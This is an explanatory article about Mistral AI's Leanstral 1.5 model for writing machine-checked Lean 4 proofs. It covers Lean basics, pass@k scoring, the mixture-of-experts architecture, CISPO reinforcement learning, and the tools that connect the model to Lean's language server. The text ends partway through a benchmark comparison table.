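# Leanstral 1.5: Mistral's open model for writing machine-checked proofs in Lean 4

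## What Leanstral 1.5 is and what Lean does

Leanstral 1.5 is an AI model that writes mathematical definitions and proofs in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant that checks every step of an argument. The French company Mistral AI released it in mid-2026 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. A user can give it a theorem to prove, a broken proof to repair or a half-finished project to extend. The model then edits files, runs Lean, reads the errors and revises, sometimes for hours. Mistral AI's announcement, *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), reports that the model solved 587 of 672 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and found five bugs in open-source software that nobody had reported on GitHub.

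Language models make mistakes in proofs, and a mistake in a long English proof can be hard to find. A proof in Lean is code that a program checks, so people don't have to do most of that search themselves. They still have to judge whether the code states the right theorem.

### Lean, by way of one small theorem

Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. Lean's official textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, explains that a computer can help find a proof or verify one that somebody else proposes. Lean was built around verification but also has a good deal of automation for finding proofs, and Leanstral adds to this. Lean is also a full programming language. Once someone has described a program in mathematical terms, the claim that it works correctly is a theorem like any other, so one model can work on both algebra and software.

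The example is the fact that the sum of two even integers is even. ZIB (2024), a research institute in Berlin, uses it as a first exercise for newcomers. In Lean 4, with a slightly tidier proof than ZIB's, it looks like this:

```lean
theorem sum_of_even_is_even (a b : ℤ) (h₁ : Even a) (h₂ : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := h₁
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := h₂
  use s + t
  rw [hs, ht]
  ring
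```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. It introduces two integers, `a` and `b`, and the assumptions that each is even, named `h₁` and `h₂`. The conclusion, `Even (a + b)`, follows the statement's last colon. The proof comes after `by` and consists of tactics, which are instructions to Lean for building it.

"Even" has an exact meaning here: `Even a` means that there is some `r` with a = r + r. The first two tactics use this. They take out of the assumptions a number `s` with a = s + s and a number `t` with b = t + t. If the user puts the cursor after the second line, the editor displays what is now available and, after the symbol ⊢, the goal that remains:

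```
a b s : ℤ
hs : a = s + s
t : ℤ
ht : b = t + t
⊢ Even (a + b)
```

The tactic `use s + t` supplies s + t as the number whose double is a + b, and the goal becomes a + b = s + t + (s + t). Next `rw`, short for "rewrite", replaces a with s + s and b with t + t, which leaves s + s + (t + t) = s + t + (s + t). The `ring` tactic proves equations of this sort by the ordinary rules of algebra. No goals remain, so the proof is complete.

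If the author forgets the last line, Lean marks the word `by` in red and gives an error message containing the goal still open, in this case the equation about s and t. This shows the author how far the proof got. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes the working cycle of a human Lean user as attempting a proof, inspecting the error or the goal, searching the library for a missing result, editing and rechecking. The AI agents in that project follow the same cycle with the same tools, and Leanstral works in broadly the same way.

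An author who has no proof yet can write `sorry` in its place. Lean accepts the file but warns that the declaration uses `sorry`. The textbook *Mathematics in Lean* states Fermat's Last Theorem in a single line and puts `sorry` where the proof would go. `sorry` relies on an axiom from which any statement follows, so Lean's reference manual rules it out for finished proofs.

The placeholder `sorry` is very useful in unfinished proofs. Miller (2024) explained on the Lean community's chat that a proof that applies a lemma depends only on the lemma's statement, not on how it was proved. A mathematician or a model can therefore state ten lemmas with `sorry` in place of their proofs, derive the main theorem from them, and prove the lemmas later in any order. Large projects measure completion by how many `sorry` placeholders remain. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*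 = RE* (2026), which concerns a result in quantum complexity theory, reports a finished library of 126,367 lines in 337 files with zero `sorry` tokens and zero custom axioms. The absence of custom axioms matters because they, too, are assumed without proof.

Tactics are programs and can have bugs, but Lean does not rely on them for correctness. Each tactic contributes to a proof term, a complete record of the argument in Lean's underlying logic, and a small core program called the kernel accepts or rejects that record. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that the program that finds a proof can be arbitrarily complex without adding to what a user has to trust, because it must express the proof in the kernel's language. This applies even to Leanstral, a neural network with 119 billion parameters, so users can rely on a proof the kernel has accepted without understanding how the model found it.

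Lean's core contains little mathematics. `Even`, `ring` and `use` all come from mathlib, the community's shared library. *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (Nabi, Vogl and Nabi, 2026) reports that mathlib holds more than 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions. It already covers the theorem about even numbers. ZIB shows that the tactic `exact?`, which searches the library for a way to close the goal, finds a one-line proof from an existing lemma. Much of the skill in writing Lean is knowing what mathlib contains and under which names.

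Nabi and colleagues tested whether a model should store this knowledge in its weights or look it up. They compared general-purpose models of 8 and 32 billion parameters with versions of the same models fine-tuned on Lean proofs. Fine-tuning raised the share of competition problems solved by 33 to 38 percentage points. Giving a model search results from mathlib, or a map of how theorems relate to each other, never added more than 3 points. This is decent evidence for training a specialist such as Leanstral, but competition problems depend less on obscure parts of the library than research projects do, so lookup could well help more in research.

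### Proving, translating and maintaining

People use "AI for Lean" to mean several tasks, which differ in what the model receives and how its success is judged. Even numbers can illustrate all of them.

In theorem proving, the model gets the Lean statement with `sorry` where the proof should be. It has to replace `sorry` with the five lines of tactics, or any others that work. The model succeeds if the kernel, which checks proofs mechanically, accepts its proof of that statement.

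Autoformalization starts earlier, with the English sentence "the sum of two even numbers is even", and the model has to produce the Lean statement. It must decide whether "numbers" means integers or natural numbers and which definition in mathlib corresponds to "even". A careless translation might come out as follows:

```lean
theorem sum_of_even_is_even (a : ℤ) (ha : Even a) : Even (a + a)
```

This is well-formed Lean, it is true, and its proof takes one line. But it covers only the case of a number added to itself, where the sum is even whether or not the number is. The formal statement is not faithful, meaning that it says something different from the original, and the kernel has no access to the original. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) states that a successful check establishes correctness relative to the formal statement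 and its dependencies, but not that an agent preserved the statement its user intended. A reader can spot the mistake at once in a statement with two variables, but it is much harder to spot one among forty definitions that build on each other. The source of a translation can also be another formal system, such as the older proof assistant Rocq.

Proof engineering means maintaining and extending a whole repository of definitions and proofs. For example, mathlib used to define an even number as one of the form 2 * c. In March 2022, Brasca and Testa (2022) discussed changing this definition on the community's chat. Testa wanted "even" to be the additive counterpart of "square", so that a = r + r would match a = r * r and the notion would make sense in more general settings. The change is mathematically trivial for integers, but it is not trivial for a library because proofs depend on the exact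 form of a definition.

A proof that finished the example with `rw [hs, ht, mul_add]` under the old definition fails under the new one, although the theorem is still true. The goal used to be 2 * s + 2 * t = 2 * (s + t), and `mul_add` multiplied out the bracket, but the new goal contains no multiplication. The version with `ring` still works, which is one reason experienced authors prefer it. The documentation of the current file, LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Algebra.Group.Even*, still records that several repairs needed an extra `two_mul`, the lemma that converts between 2 * a and a + a. To prepare for the change, mathlib's *refactor(algebra/group/to_additive + files containing even/odd)* gathered many of the scattered lemmas about parity into one file. The contributor chose which ones to move mostly by whether the move would make two files depend on each other.

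Repositories also have standards that Lean's kernel does not check, so a correct proof can still be unwelcome. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) describes contributing a few small lemmas to mathlib, including one stating that x + 1 and x − 1 have no common factor when x is even. The maintainers also asked for matching lemmas about a related notion. At least two maintainers must review every contribution, and the paper reports a surge of AI-assisted contributions, some from people who do not know the library's standards.

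On the model page, *Leanstral 1.5*, Mistral AI describes it as a "formal proof engineering model" optimised for "automated theorem proving and autoformalization". These two abilities need separate tests, because a high score in proving given statements does not show that the model can translate statements into Lean faithfully.

### Counting attempts: pass@k

A model may fail at a proof once and succeed the next time because its output involves chance. Benchmark results therefore include the number of attempts allowed. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k independent attempts solves. It suits Lean particularly well because the checker can identify the successful proofs of a fixed statement without a person having to judge them.

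To estimate pass@k for one problem, the evaluator makes n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and counts the number c that succeed. The standard formula comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021):

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The denominator is the number of groups of k attempts, and C(n−c, k) is the number of those groups that contain only failures. The fraction is the chance that a random group of k attempts contains no success, so one minus the fraction is the chance of at least one success. The benchmark score is the average over all its problems.

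Say a model makes 8 attempts at a theorem and 2 succeed. For k = 1 there are 8 groups, 6 of them failures, so pass@1 = 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. For k = 4 there are C(8, 4) = 70 groups, of which C(6, 4) = 15 contain only failed attempts, so pass@4 = 1 − 15/70 ≈ 0.79. For k = 7 the estimate is 1, because any seven of these attempts include a success.

The group-counting formula gives the correct pass@k on average. If p is the true success rate, any particular group of k independent attempts fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^k, and the average over all such groups has that same expected value. The 2021 paper shows that putting the measured success rate directly into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a result that is too low on average. For example, a measured rate of 0.25 gives a pass@4 of 1 − 0.75⁴, or 0.68. The bias arises because the curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than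 underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the formula is also practical, since one batch of, say, 200 attempts yields pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100 without any new runs.

When n equals k, the formula gives a problem a score of 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. Mistral AI's Putnam result at pass@8 is a whole number of problems, which is consistent with this scoring, but the company did not state its method in the announcement.

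The same pass@k label can also describe different procedures. Nabi and colleagues report "pass@32" for a chain of up to 32 tries in which the model sees the errors from the previous try, so the attempts are not independent and the formula above does not apply. The value of k also does not set the length of an attempt. One attempt by Leanstral can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and include hundreds of calls to Lean, while an attempt by an older prover may be a single proof written straight through. Two systems with the same pass@8 may therefore have had very different opportunities to correct their mistakes.

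### From March to July 2026

Mistral AI released the first Leanstral on March 16, 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). In a post that month, the company said it wanted coding agents to write programs and also prove that they meet strict specifications, which are formal statements of what a program should do. People would then state what they want instead of debugging machine-written code. Leanstral was a first step towards this goal. Mistral said it had trained the model for "realistic formal repositories", unlike provers that wrap a large general-purpose model or concentrate on single mathematical problems.

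One demonstration in the post shows the everyday proof engineering that the company had in mind for the model. A user of a question-and-answer site had a script that stopped compiling under a release candidate of Lean too recent for the model's training data. The script used `def` to introduce `T2` as another name for lists of true-or-false values, and an `rw` step no longer treated the two as the same. Leanstral wrote test code that reproduced the failure, traced it to the way `def` hides what a name stands for, and proposed `abbrev`, which keeps the definition visible. The work was competent, but this is a single case that the company selected.

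Mistral released Leanstral 1.5 on June 30, 2026, according to the changelog and model page. It retired the first version the same day and named 1.5 as its replacement. The changelog describes 1.5 as an update with "improved SFT mixture quality and extended long-context reasoning". SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate worked examples, and the mixture is the set of examples the developer chooses to combine. Long-context reasoning is the ability to keep working on a problem when the history of files, errors and earlier attempts has grown very long. Both versions have a maximum context of 256,000 tokens, so 1.5 presumably uses that space better and is better at continuing work that exceeds it.

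Most readers will have seen the post "Leanstral 1.5: Proof Abundance for All", which appeared two days later, on July 2, with the benchmark scores and the bug-finding study. By then the changelog already listed September 30 as the date the free hosted version would end. The post also describes training in much more detail than the changelog's single line, with supervised fine-tuning as the middle stage of the process.

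## The network and how it was trained

Leanstral 1.5 is a specialised version of Mistral Small 4, a general-purpose model. Both are mixture-of-experts networks, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token. This reduces the computation per token, which suits a prover because one attempt at a proof can run to millions of tokens.

### 128 experts, four at a time

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes the result. An ordinary ("dense") model has one feed-forward network per layer, and every token uses all of it. A mixture-of-experts model has many smaller ones, called experts. In each of these layers, a small extra network called the router scores the experts for each token. The token goes through the few experts with the highest scores, and the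 layer adds their outputs, weighted by score. Training adjusts the router and the experts together, without anyone assigning the experts subjects such as algebra or Rust.

The model card, Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*, lists 128 experts with 4 active per token, and 119 billion parameters of which 6.5 billion are active. A configuration file for this type of network, NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.mistral4.configuration*, makes it possible to work out where these numbers come from. By default the network has 36 layers. Each has 128 experts for the router to choose from, plus one shared expert that every token uses. A token is a vector of 4,096 numbers, and an expert works with 2,048 numbers internally. An expert of the usual design consists of three matrices of 4,096 × 2,048, or about 25.2 million parameters. This gives:

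- all experts: 129 × 36 × 25.2 million ≈ 117 billion parameters
- experts that one token uses: 5 × 36 × 25.2 million ≈ 4.5 billion parameters

Attention adds about 1 billion parameters to both figures, and the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back add another 1.1 billion. The total is 119 billion, with 6.6 billion active, which agrees with the 6.63 billion (5.6%) listed for Mistral Small 4 in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) gives 6 billion active, or 8 billion with the embedding and output layers. The arithmetic above gives 5.6 billion without those layers and 6.6 billion with them, so it is unclear what else the 8 billion includes.

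Using only some of the parameters for each token saves a lot of computation. A network does roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter a token uses. With 6.5 billion active parameters, it does 13 billion operations per token, while a dense model of 119 billion parameters would need 238 billion, about 18 times as many. This estimate leaves out the work of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. That work grows with the number of earlier tokens, and using experts doesn't reduce it.

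Raschka notes that the previous Mistral Small was a dense model with 24 billion parameters. Small 4 therefore stores about five times as many parameters but uses roughly a quarter as many per token. Mistral AI reports that Small 4 handles three times as many requests per second as Mistral Small 3 in a setup tuned for throughput, which is about the gain one would expect from using fewer parameters per token.

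Splitting a layer into many small experts may also make the model better for the same amount of computation. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), from the Chinese company MiniMax, compares two networks, each with 17.8 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, and trained on 500 billion tokens. One had 32 large experts per layer and used 2 of them, while the other had 128 small ones and used 8. This raises the number of possible combinations in a layer from 496 to more than a trillion. The network with small experts scored higher on a set of competition mathematics problems (24.1 versus 19.6) and on a programming test (32.5 versus 29.7), but gained only 0.4 points on general knowledge. Leanstral also has 128 experts per layer but uses only 4, so the result supports using many small experts more than it supports Mistral's exact numbers.

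### What sparsity does not save

All 119 billion parameters have to be in memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, Mixtral, an earlier mixture-of-experts model from Mistral, also needs all 45 billion of its parameters loaded, although it uses only as much computation as a 14-billion-parameter model.

The released Leanstral weights take 8 bits each, according to *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B BF16*, a conversion by the outside developer sahilchachra. The weights alone therefore take about 119 gigabytes, more than a single 80-gigabyte H100 GPU can hold. The example command on Leanstral's model card splits the model across four GPUs. For Mistral Small 4, which is the same size, vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603* recommends two H200 or B200 GPUs, which have more memory than the H100.

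Users can shrink the model by rounding its weights more coarsely. *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B MLX 4bit*, by mvid, is a version for Apple computers that uses about 4.6 bits per weight and takes up about 68 gigabytes. Its 36 routers, one per layer, stay at 8 bits because a small rounding error in a router can send a token to a different expert, while a similar error in an expert changes its output only slightly.

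The history of a long proof also takes up memory. The model stores a record of every earlier token in each layer to avoid recomputing it. With 32 attention heads, each storing a key and a value of 128 numbers, a full record would take 8,192 numbers per token and layer. Mistral Small 4 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed record of 320 numbers instead. Raschka puts this at 22.5 KiB per token over all layers, against 248 KiB for MiniMax's M2.7. A history of 200,000 tokens, the most that Leanstral's model card recommends, takes about 4.3 GiB, where a full record would take about 110 GiB. mvid warns that the Apple engine loses this saving because it expands the record to its full size, so long sessions use a lot of memory.

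### From Mistral Small 4 to Leanstral 1.5

Mistral AI's governance page *Leanstral* lists Mistral Small 4 as the base model of the family and both Leanstrals as specialised versions of it. The model card for 1.5 instead lists its base model as `Leanstral-2603`, the first Leanstral, from March 2026. The two entries are consistent if Mistral turned Small 4 into the first Leanstral and then trained that further to make 1.5.

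This is the most likely reading, but the base-model field is a label that the publisher fills in, and Mistral did not state in the announcement which weights it started from when training 1.5. This matters for judging the training method, because if 1.5 started from the first Leanstral, its scores also reflect what that model had already learned about Lean. Small 4 accepts images as well as text, and Leanstral's relation to it explains why Leanstral does too, though it hardly needs images for Lean.

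### Three stages of training

According to its announcement, Mistral AI trained Leanstral 1.5 with mid-training, supervised fine-tuning, and then reinforcement learning using an algorithm called CISPO. The announcement describes only the reinforcement learning in any detail. CISPO comes from *MiniMax-M1* (2025), which documents a very similar sequence for another mixture-of-experts model. M1 can therefore show what the stages usually involve, though its figures are not Leanstral's.

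Mid-training takes a model already trained on a huge general collection of text and trains it further on text chosen for the intended field. The model still predicts the next token, and training still adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The network's structure stays the same, but its weights hold more knowledge of the field. MiniMax trained M1 on another 7.5 trillion tokens at this stage and raised the share of science, code, books and reasoning to 70%. It also extended the context from 32,000 tokens to 1 million in four steps, because extending it too fast could make training break down. For a Lean model, the obvious material would be Lean repositories and mathematical texts, but Mistral does not say in the announcement what it used.

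In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with a good response or, for an agent, records a whole session of edits, commands and results. The model still trains by predicting tokens, but from these examples it learns how to carry out a task. MiniMax used long chains of reasoning, about 60% of them on mathematics and code.

At this stage, a few thousand demonstrations can be enough to teach a model a form of response. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) wanted a 7-billion-parameter Lean prover to also grade practice problems. It gave its grade in the required format only 54.7% of the time. Fine-tuning on 2,048 well-formatted examples raised this to over 99%. Demonstrations can't teach a model whether its own proofs work, though, because they show it only proofs written by others.

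The "improved SFT mixture" in the changelog could mean better demonstrations, a better balance between kinds of task, or both.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and a program scores them. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. M1 compares several attempts at the same problem. The advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 2 of 8 attempts at a theorem succeed, with reward 1, and the other 6 fail, with reward 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Success on a hard theorem counts for more than success on an easy one because its reward is further above the average. If all 8 attempts fail, every advantage is zero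 and the model learns nothing from them.

### Two places to practise

Mistral AI trained Leanstral 1.5 in two reinforcement learning environments, which are settings where a model acts and receives rewards.

In the multiturn environment, the model receives a theorem statement and must prove or disprove it. The model submits a proof, and the attempt succeeds if Lean compiles it. Otherwise the model gets the compiler's messages, revises the proof and submits again, until it solves the problem or uses up its budget. The announcement does not specify whether the budget counts tokens, submissions or both.

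To see how this could go, take the theorem about even numbers again, but with the assumption about `b` missing:

```lean
theorem sum_is_even (a b : ℤ) (h₁ : Even a) : Even (a + b)
```

A model might begin with the usual proof, and Lean would reject the line that uses `h₂`, since no such assumption exists. The model could look for another way to show that `b` is even and fail again. At some point it should notice that 0 is even and 0 + 1 is not. It can then prove the negation:

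```lean
theorem sum_is_not_always_even : ¬ ∀ a b : ℤ, Even a → Even (a + b)
```

The proof consists of the counterexample a = 0, b = 1. Proving the negation is the standard way to disprove a statement in Lean, though the announcement doesn't describe the format Mistral required.

False statements like this one are common in training data. Far more mathematics problems are written in ordinary language than in Lean, so developers have models translate them, and the translations contain errors. Bailey and colleagues took 5,000 problems from one such collection and removed about a third, which GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, had judged impossible to prove because of a translation error. This left 3,323. If only proofs are rewarded, every attempt at such a problem fails and all the advantages are zero, so the attempts provide no training signal even though the model has probably used its whole budget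 on each one. Rewarding disproofs makes many of these problems usable. It is also a safer filter than another model's judgment, because Lean checks the disproof.

The ability to disprove statements is also useful after training. People formalising new mathematics sometimes state a lemma wrongly, and a counterexample then helps them much more than a long series of failed proofs. In software verification, disproving a property that a program should have may point to a bug.

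Disproofs don't catch every bad translation. If a statement's assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, so the model can prove the statement. The model can also prove a translation that is true but too weak, like the earlier one about a + a. In both cases, it earns its reward for a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Some false statements are also hard to disprove, and attempts on them keep using up budget without the model learning anything.

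The code-agent environment is closer to a developer's work. The model starts in a plain file system with a list of theorems to prove. It can edit files, run shell commands and get the current goals, errors and types from Lean's language server, the program that supplies such information to an editor. It decides which files to read, whether to add auxiliary lemmas and when to test its work. One example Mistral AI gives of a task is completing the partial proofs in a repository. Some tasks are too long for the model's context, so it has to continue from a summary of its earlier work. At the end, Mistral's version of the checking program SafeVerify compares the result with the list of theorems, and the reward is based on this check.

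The two environments train different habits. In the multiturn environment, the model works on a single theorem and automatically receives Lean's feedback after each submission. In the code agent environment, it gets only the information it asks for, and a bad decision about a file's structure may cause trouble much later. Code agent training presumably matters more for work on repositories, but the announcement gives no scores for a model trained in only one environment.

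A trustworthy reward is easier to set up for Lean proofs than for ordinary programming, because a theorem's statement defines success for every possible input, so no tests are needed. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes how MiniMax built coding exercises from real changes on GitHub. For a bug fix, some tests must fail before the change and pass after it, and others must pass both times to show that the fix broke nothing else. The tests may not match the written description of the problem, so MiniMax had a model check that they did and fill in missing information.

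### How CISPO differs from PPO

CISPO uses the attempts and rewards from the environments to update the model's weights. The name stands for "clipped importance-sampling-weight policy optimization", where "policy" means the model being trained. The method addresses a problem that arises when developers reuse attempts to save money.

Generating long attempts takes a lot of computation, so training collects a batch of them and uses it for several updates, 16 in MiniMax's experiments. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that produced the attempts. For each token, the probability ratio r measures this difference by dividing the probability the current model gives the token by the probability the old model gave it. Weighting each token by r corrects for the difference, but a few very large ratios can dominate an update and make training unstable.

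Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard method, deals with this by clipping the objective. *MiniMax-M1* gives its main part as follows, leaving aside a penalty for straying too far from a reference model:

```
J_PPO = E[ 1/|o| · Σ_t min( r_t · A_t , clip(r_t, 1−ε, 1+ε) · A_t ) ]
```

E is an average over problems and attempts, o is an attempt with |o| tokens, t runs over these tokens, and A is the advantage. The function `clip` moves any ratio outside the range from 1−ε to 1+ε to the nearest end of that range. CISPO clips only the weight, and puts it in front of the logarithm of the token's probability:

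```
J_CISPO = E[ 1/(|o_1|+…+|o_G|) · Σ_i Σ_t sg(w_i,t) · A_i,t · log π(o_i,t | q, o_i,<t) ]

w_i,t = clip(r_i,t, 1−ε_low, 1+ε_high)
```

Here i runs over the G attempts at problem q, and π is the probability the current model assigns to a token given everything before it. `sg`, for "stop-gradient", means treating the weight as a fixed number when computing the model's update. In practice MiniMax set no effective lower limit and tuned only the upper one.

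If a token has an advantage of +1 and its probability is 1% under the old model and 3% under the current one, its ratio is 3. With ε at 0.2, the value that *CE-GPPO* (2025) uses for both CISPO and a close relative of PPO, the upper limit is 1.2. PPO takes the smaller of 3 × 1 and 1.2 × 1, which is 1.2. Small changes to the model don't change this value, so its gradient is zero and the token has no influence on the update. CISPO multiplies the gradient of the token's log-probability by 1.2, so the token still moves the model in the same direction, at 1.2 times the standard strength instead of 3 times.

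The table gives the multiplier for that gradient in this case and some others, with no lower limit for CISPO.

| Ratio | Advantage | No clipping | PPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | +1 | 3 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | −1 | −3 | −3 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

PPO drops a token from the update once the model has moved far enough in the desired direction. If the model has moved the wrong way, as in the third row, PPO applies the full correction and CISPO applies a weaker one.

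PPO's limit affects rare tokens most. A token that starts at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, while one that starts at 90% can never reach it, because its probability would have to be 108%. MiniMax noticed this with words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark a change of direction in a chain of reasoning. Its base model rarely produced these words, their ratios rose quickly, and PPO-style clipping excluded them from updates after the first.

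Something similar may happen in long Lean proofs. For example, a proof by induction might work only if the author first generalises over a second variable, but the model might nearly always leave out the word `generalizing`. If one attempt included the word and succeeded, PPO would stop reinforcing it after a small rise in its probability, until the next batch, while CISPO would continue. The same could apply to introducing an unexpected lemma or switching from a proof to a disproof. This is an inference from how the algorithms work, as Mistral's announcement doesn't compare CISPO with another method.

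The formulas also average differently, which could matter for long proofs. The PPO version above averages over each attempt separately, so a token in an attempt of 100,000 tokens counts a hundredth as much as one in an attempt of 1,000. The CISPO version averages over all tokens in the group, so they count equally, a feature MiniMax took from earlier work. Neither formula identifies the decisive step, because with a single reward at the end, every token in a successful attempt has the same advantage, including those in dead ends.

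### Does CISPO work better?

The evidence for CISPO from general mathematics is good. MiniMax trained the same 32-billion-parameter model with different algorithms and tested it on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. CISPO matched DAPO, a variant of PPO-style clipping with a higher upper limit, in half as many training steps. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, found that CISPO reached a much higher final success rate than DAPO on mathematics problems with checkable answers. CISPO was only marginally better than GSPO, which computes one ratio for a whole response.

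CISPO may also suit this type of network. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that capping the weights biases the updates slightly but makes them less erratic. It adds that both CISPO and GSPO came from organisations training large mixture-of-experts models, where the ratios for single tokens are particularly unstable. Even in a dense model, the ratios can be distorted because the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the last layer of a dense model, the final success rate rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

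In the one test on Lean proofs, however, CISPO did worst. Bailey and colleagues compared it with two other reinforcement learning methods on their 3,323 Lean problems, tuning the learning rate for each method. CISPO did worst because of entropy collapse, meaning that the model's attempts became so alike that it stopped finding new proofs. The best method was simpler and trained only on correct proofs of problems that the model solved at most half the time.

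This is a real warning, but I would not expect it to carry over directly to Leanstral.

Bailey and colleagues used a much smaller model that had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning on Lean. It wrote each proof in one go, without compiler messages, and trained repeatedly on the same fixed set of problems. They also counted how many of those problems the model ever solved, a measure that rewards variety. Leanstral's training differed in at least the first two respects. Still, the result shows that keeping rare tokens in the update does not guarantee varied attempts.

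### What the announcement leaves out

The post names an algorithm and describes two environments, but does not give enough detail to repeat the training. It omits the amount of text used in mid-training, the source of the demonstrations, how many theorem statements the model was trained on, and who or what wrote them. It also leaves out the value of CISPO's upper limit, the number of attempts per problem, how training was divided between the environments, and the hardware, duration and cost. For M1, by contrast, *MiniMax-M1* reports that the full reinforcement learning run took three weeks on 512 H800 GPUs, at a rental cost of $534,700.

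The post also has no ablations, which are experiments that remove one ingredient at a time to measure its effect. In the changelog, Mistral AI credits better fine-tuning data and longer reasoning, while in the announcement it emphasizes reinforcement learning. Any of these, or more computation, could account for most of the improvement over the first Leanstral.

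## How the model works through a long proof

Leanstral edits, checks and revises a long proof through a harness, a program that runs the model's commands and returns the output. Mistral recommends its own harness, a terminal program called Vibe. According to its README (Mistral AI, *Mistral Vibe*), Vibe gives a model a shell, code search, a to-do list and a way to delegate work to subagents.

### A session in a repository

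Suppose a repository contains the earlier theorem about sums of even integers, and another file has this unfinished one:

```lean
theorem sq_add_self_even (n : ℤ) : Even (n ^ 2 + n) := by
  sorry
```

The following session is invented, but it uses real tools. The model searches the repository for `sorry`, opens the file and asks the language server for the goal at that line, which is `⊢ Even (n ^ 2 + n)`. Since n² + n is a sum, the model tries the theorem it already has and replaces `sorry` with `apply sum_of_even_is_even`. Lean reports an error, "unsolved goals", and lists them:

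```
case h₁
n : ℤ
⊢ Even (n ^ 2)

case h₂
n : ℤ
⊢ Even n
```

The `apply` step was legal, so Lean has no complaint about it. But nobody can prove the second goal, because n may be odd, and the model has to notice this for itself. It then sees that n² + n equals n(n + 1), a product of two neighbouring integers. It adds a lemma about such products, with `sorry` for a proof, and derives the theorem from it:

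```lean
theorem even_mul_next (n : ℤ) : Even (n * (n + 1)) := by
  sorry

theorem sq_add_self_even (n : ℤ) : Even (n ^ 2 + n) := by
  have h : n ^ 2 + n = n * (n + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact even_mul_next n
```

Lean now gives only a warning about the `sorry`, so the plan works and just the lemma is missing. The model searches mathlib for theorems of the form `Even (_ * (_ + 1))` and finds one for natural numbers and one for integers. It replaces the `sorry` with `exact Int.even_mul_succ_self n`, and the warning disappears. Finally, it rebuilds the whole project in case the change broke a file that depends on this one.

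Working in small edits like these makes a big difference. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026) compared a harness that works this way with AxProverBase, which has the model write out a complete new proof after each round of feedback. Both used Google's Gemini 3 Flash with a limit of $20 per problem. The harness with small edits solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems, compared with 18 for AxProverBase. On one problem from 1972, AxProverBase used up its $20 on 287 builds, 175 of which failed because of a bad import line. The other harness solved it for 15 cents, with 20 edits, three side experiments and one submission. The two harnesses also differ in other ways, so the gap can't all be attributed to small edits.

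### What lean-lsp-mcp supplies

A model can do all this with a shell and the Lean compiler, but it would have to recompile files and dig the relevant facts out of long printouts. Dressler's *lean-lsp-mcp* (2025) is a free tool server that gives it direct access to Lean's language server. "MCP" stands for Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to language models. The most useful tools for a session like the one above are:

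| Tool | What the model gets |
|---|---|
| `lean_goal` | the goal before and after a given line |
| `lean_diagnostic_messages` | errors and warnings, with their positions |
| `lean_multi_attempt` | the results of several tactics tried at the same point |
| `lean_local_search` | confirmation that a name exists in the project or standard library |
| `lean_loogle` | library theorems that match a name or pattern |
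| `lean_leansearch` | library theorems that match a description in English |
| `lean_verify` | the axioms a theorem depends on |
| `lean_build` | a rebuild of the whole project |

The local search is partly meant to keep models from using lemma names that don't exist. Most searches that use outside websites allow only three requests per 30 seconds, a limit that an agent that searches often can easily exceed. Users can, however, run Loogle, the pattern search, on their own machines.

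Mistral AI wrote in March 2026 that it had trained the first Leanstral specifically to perform as well as possible with the lean-lsp-mcp server. For version 1.5, it calls the server optional but "highly recommended". The 1.5 announcement does not name the tool server that connected the model to the language server during training.

### Do better tools mean more proofs?

Viennot, Baudart and Lelarge (2026), in *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface*, tested lean-lsp-mcp against simpler tools. They first had Claude Fable 5 build a tool server for the proof assistant Rocq one feature at a time, testing most features on smaller models and dropping those that didn't help. They then ported the result to Lean. Claude Sonnet 5 attempted 60 Putnam problems, 20 each of easy, medium and hard, twice with each set of tools:

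| Tools | Attempts that succeeded | Cost per solved problem | Time per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler only | 33% | $0.12 | 82 s |
| lean-lsp-mcp | 42% | $0.14 | 86 s |
| Server ported from Rocq | 33% | $0.11 | 64 s |

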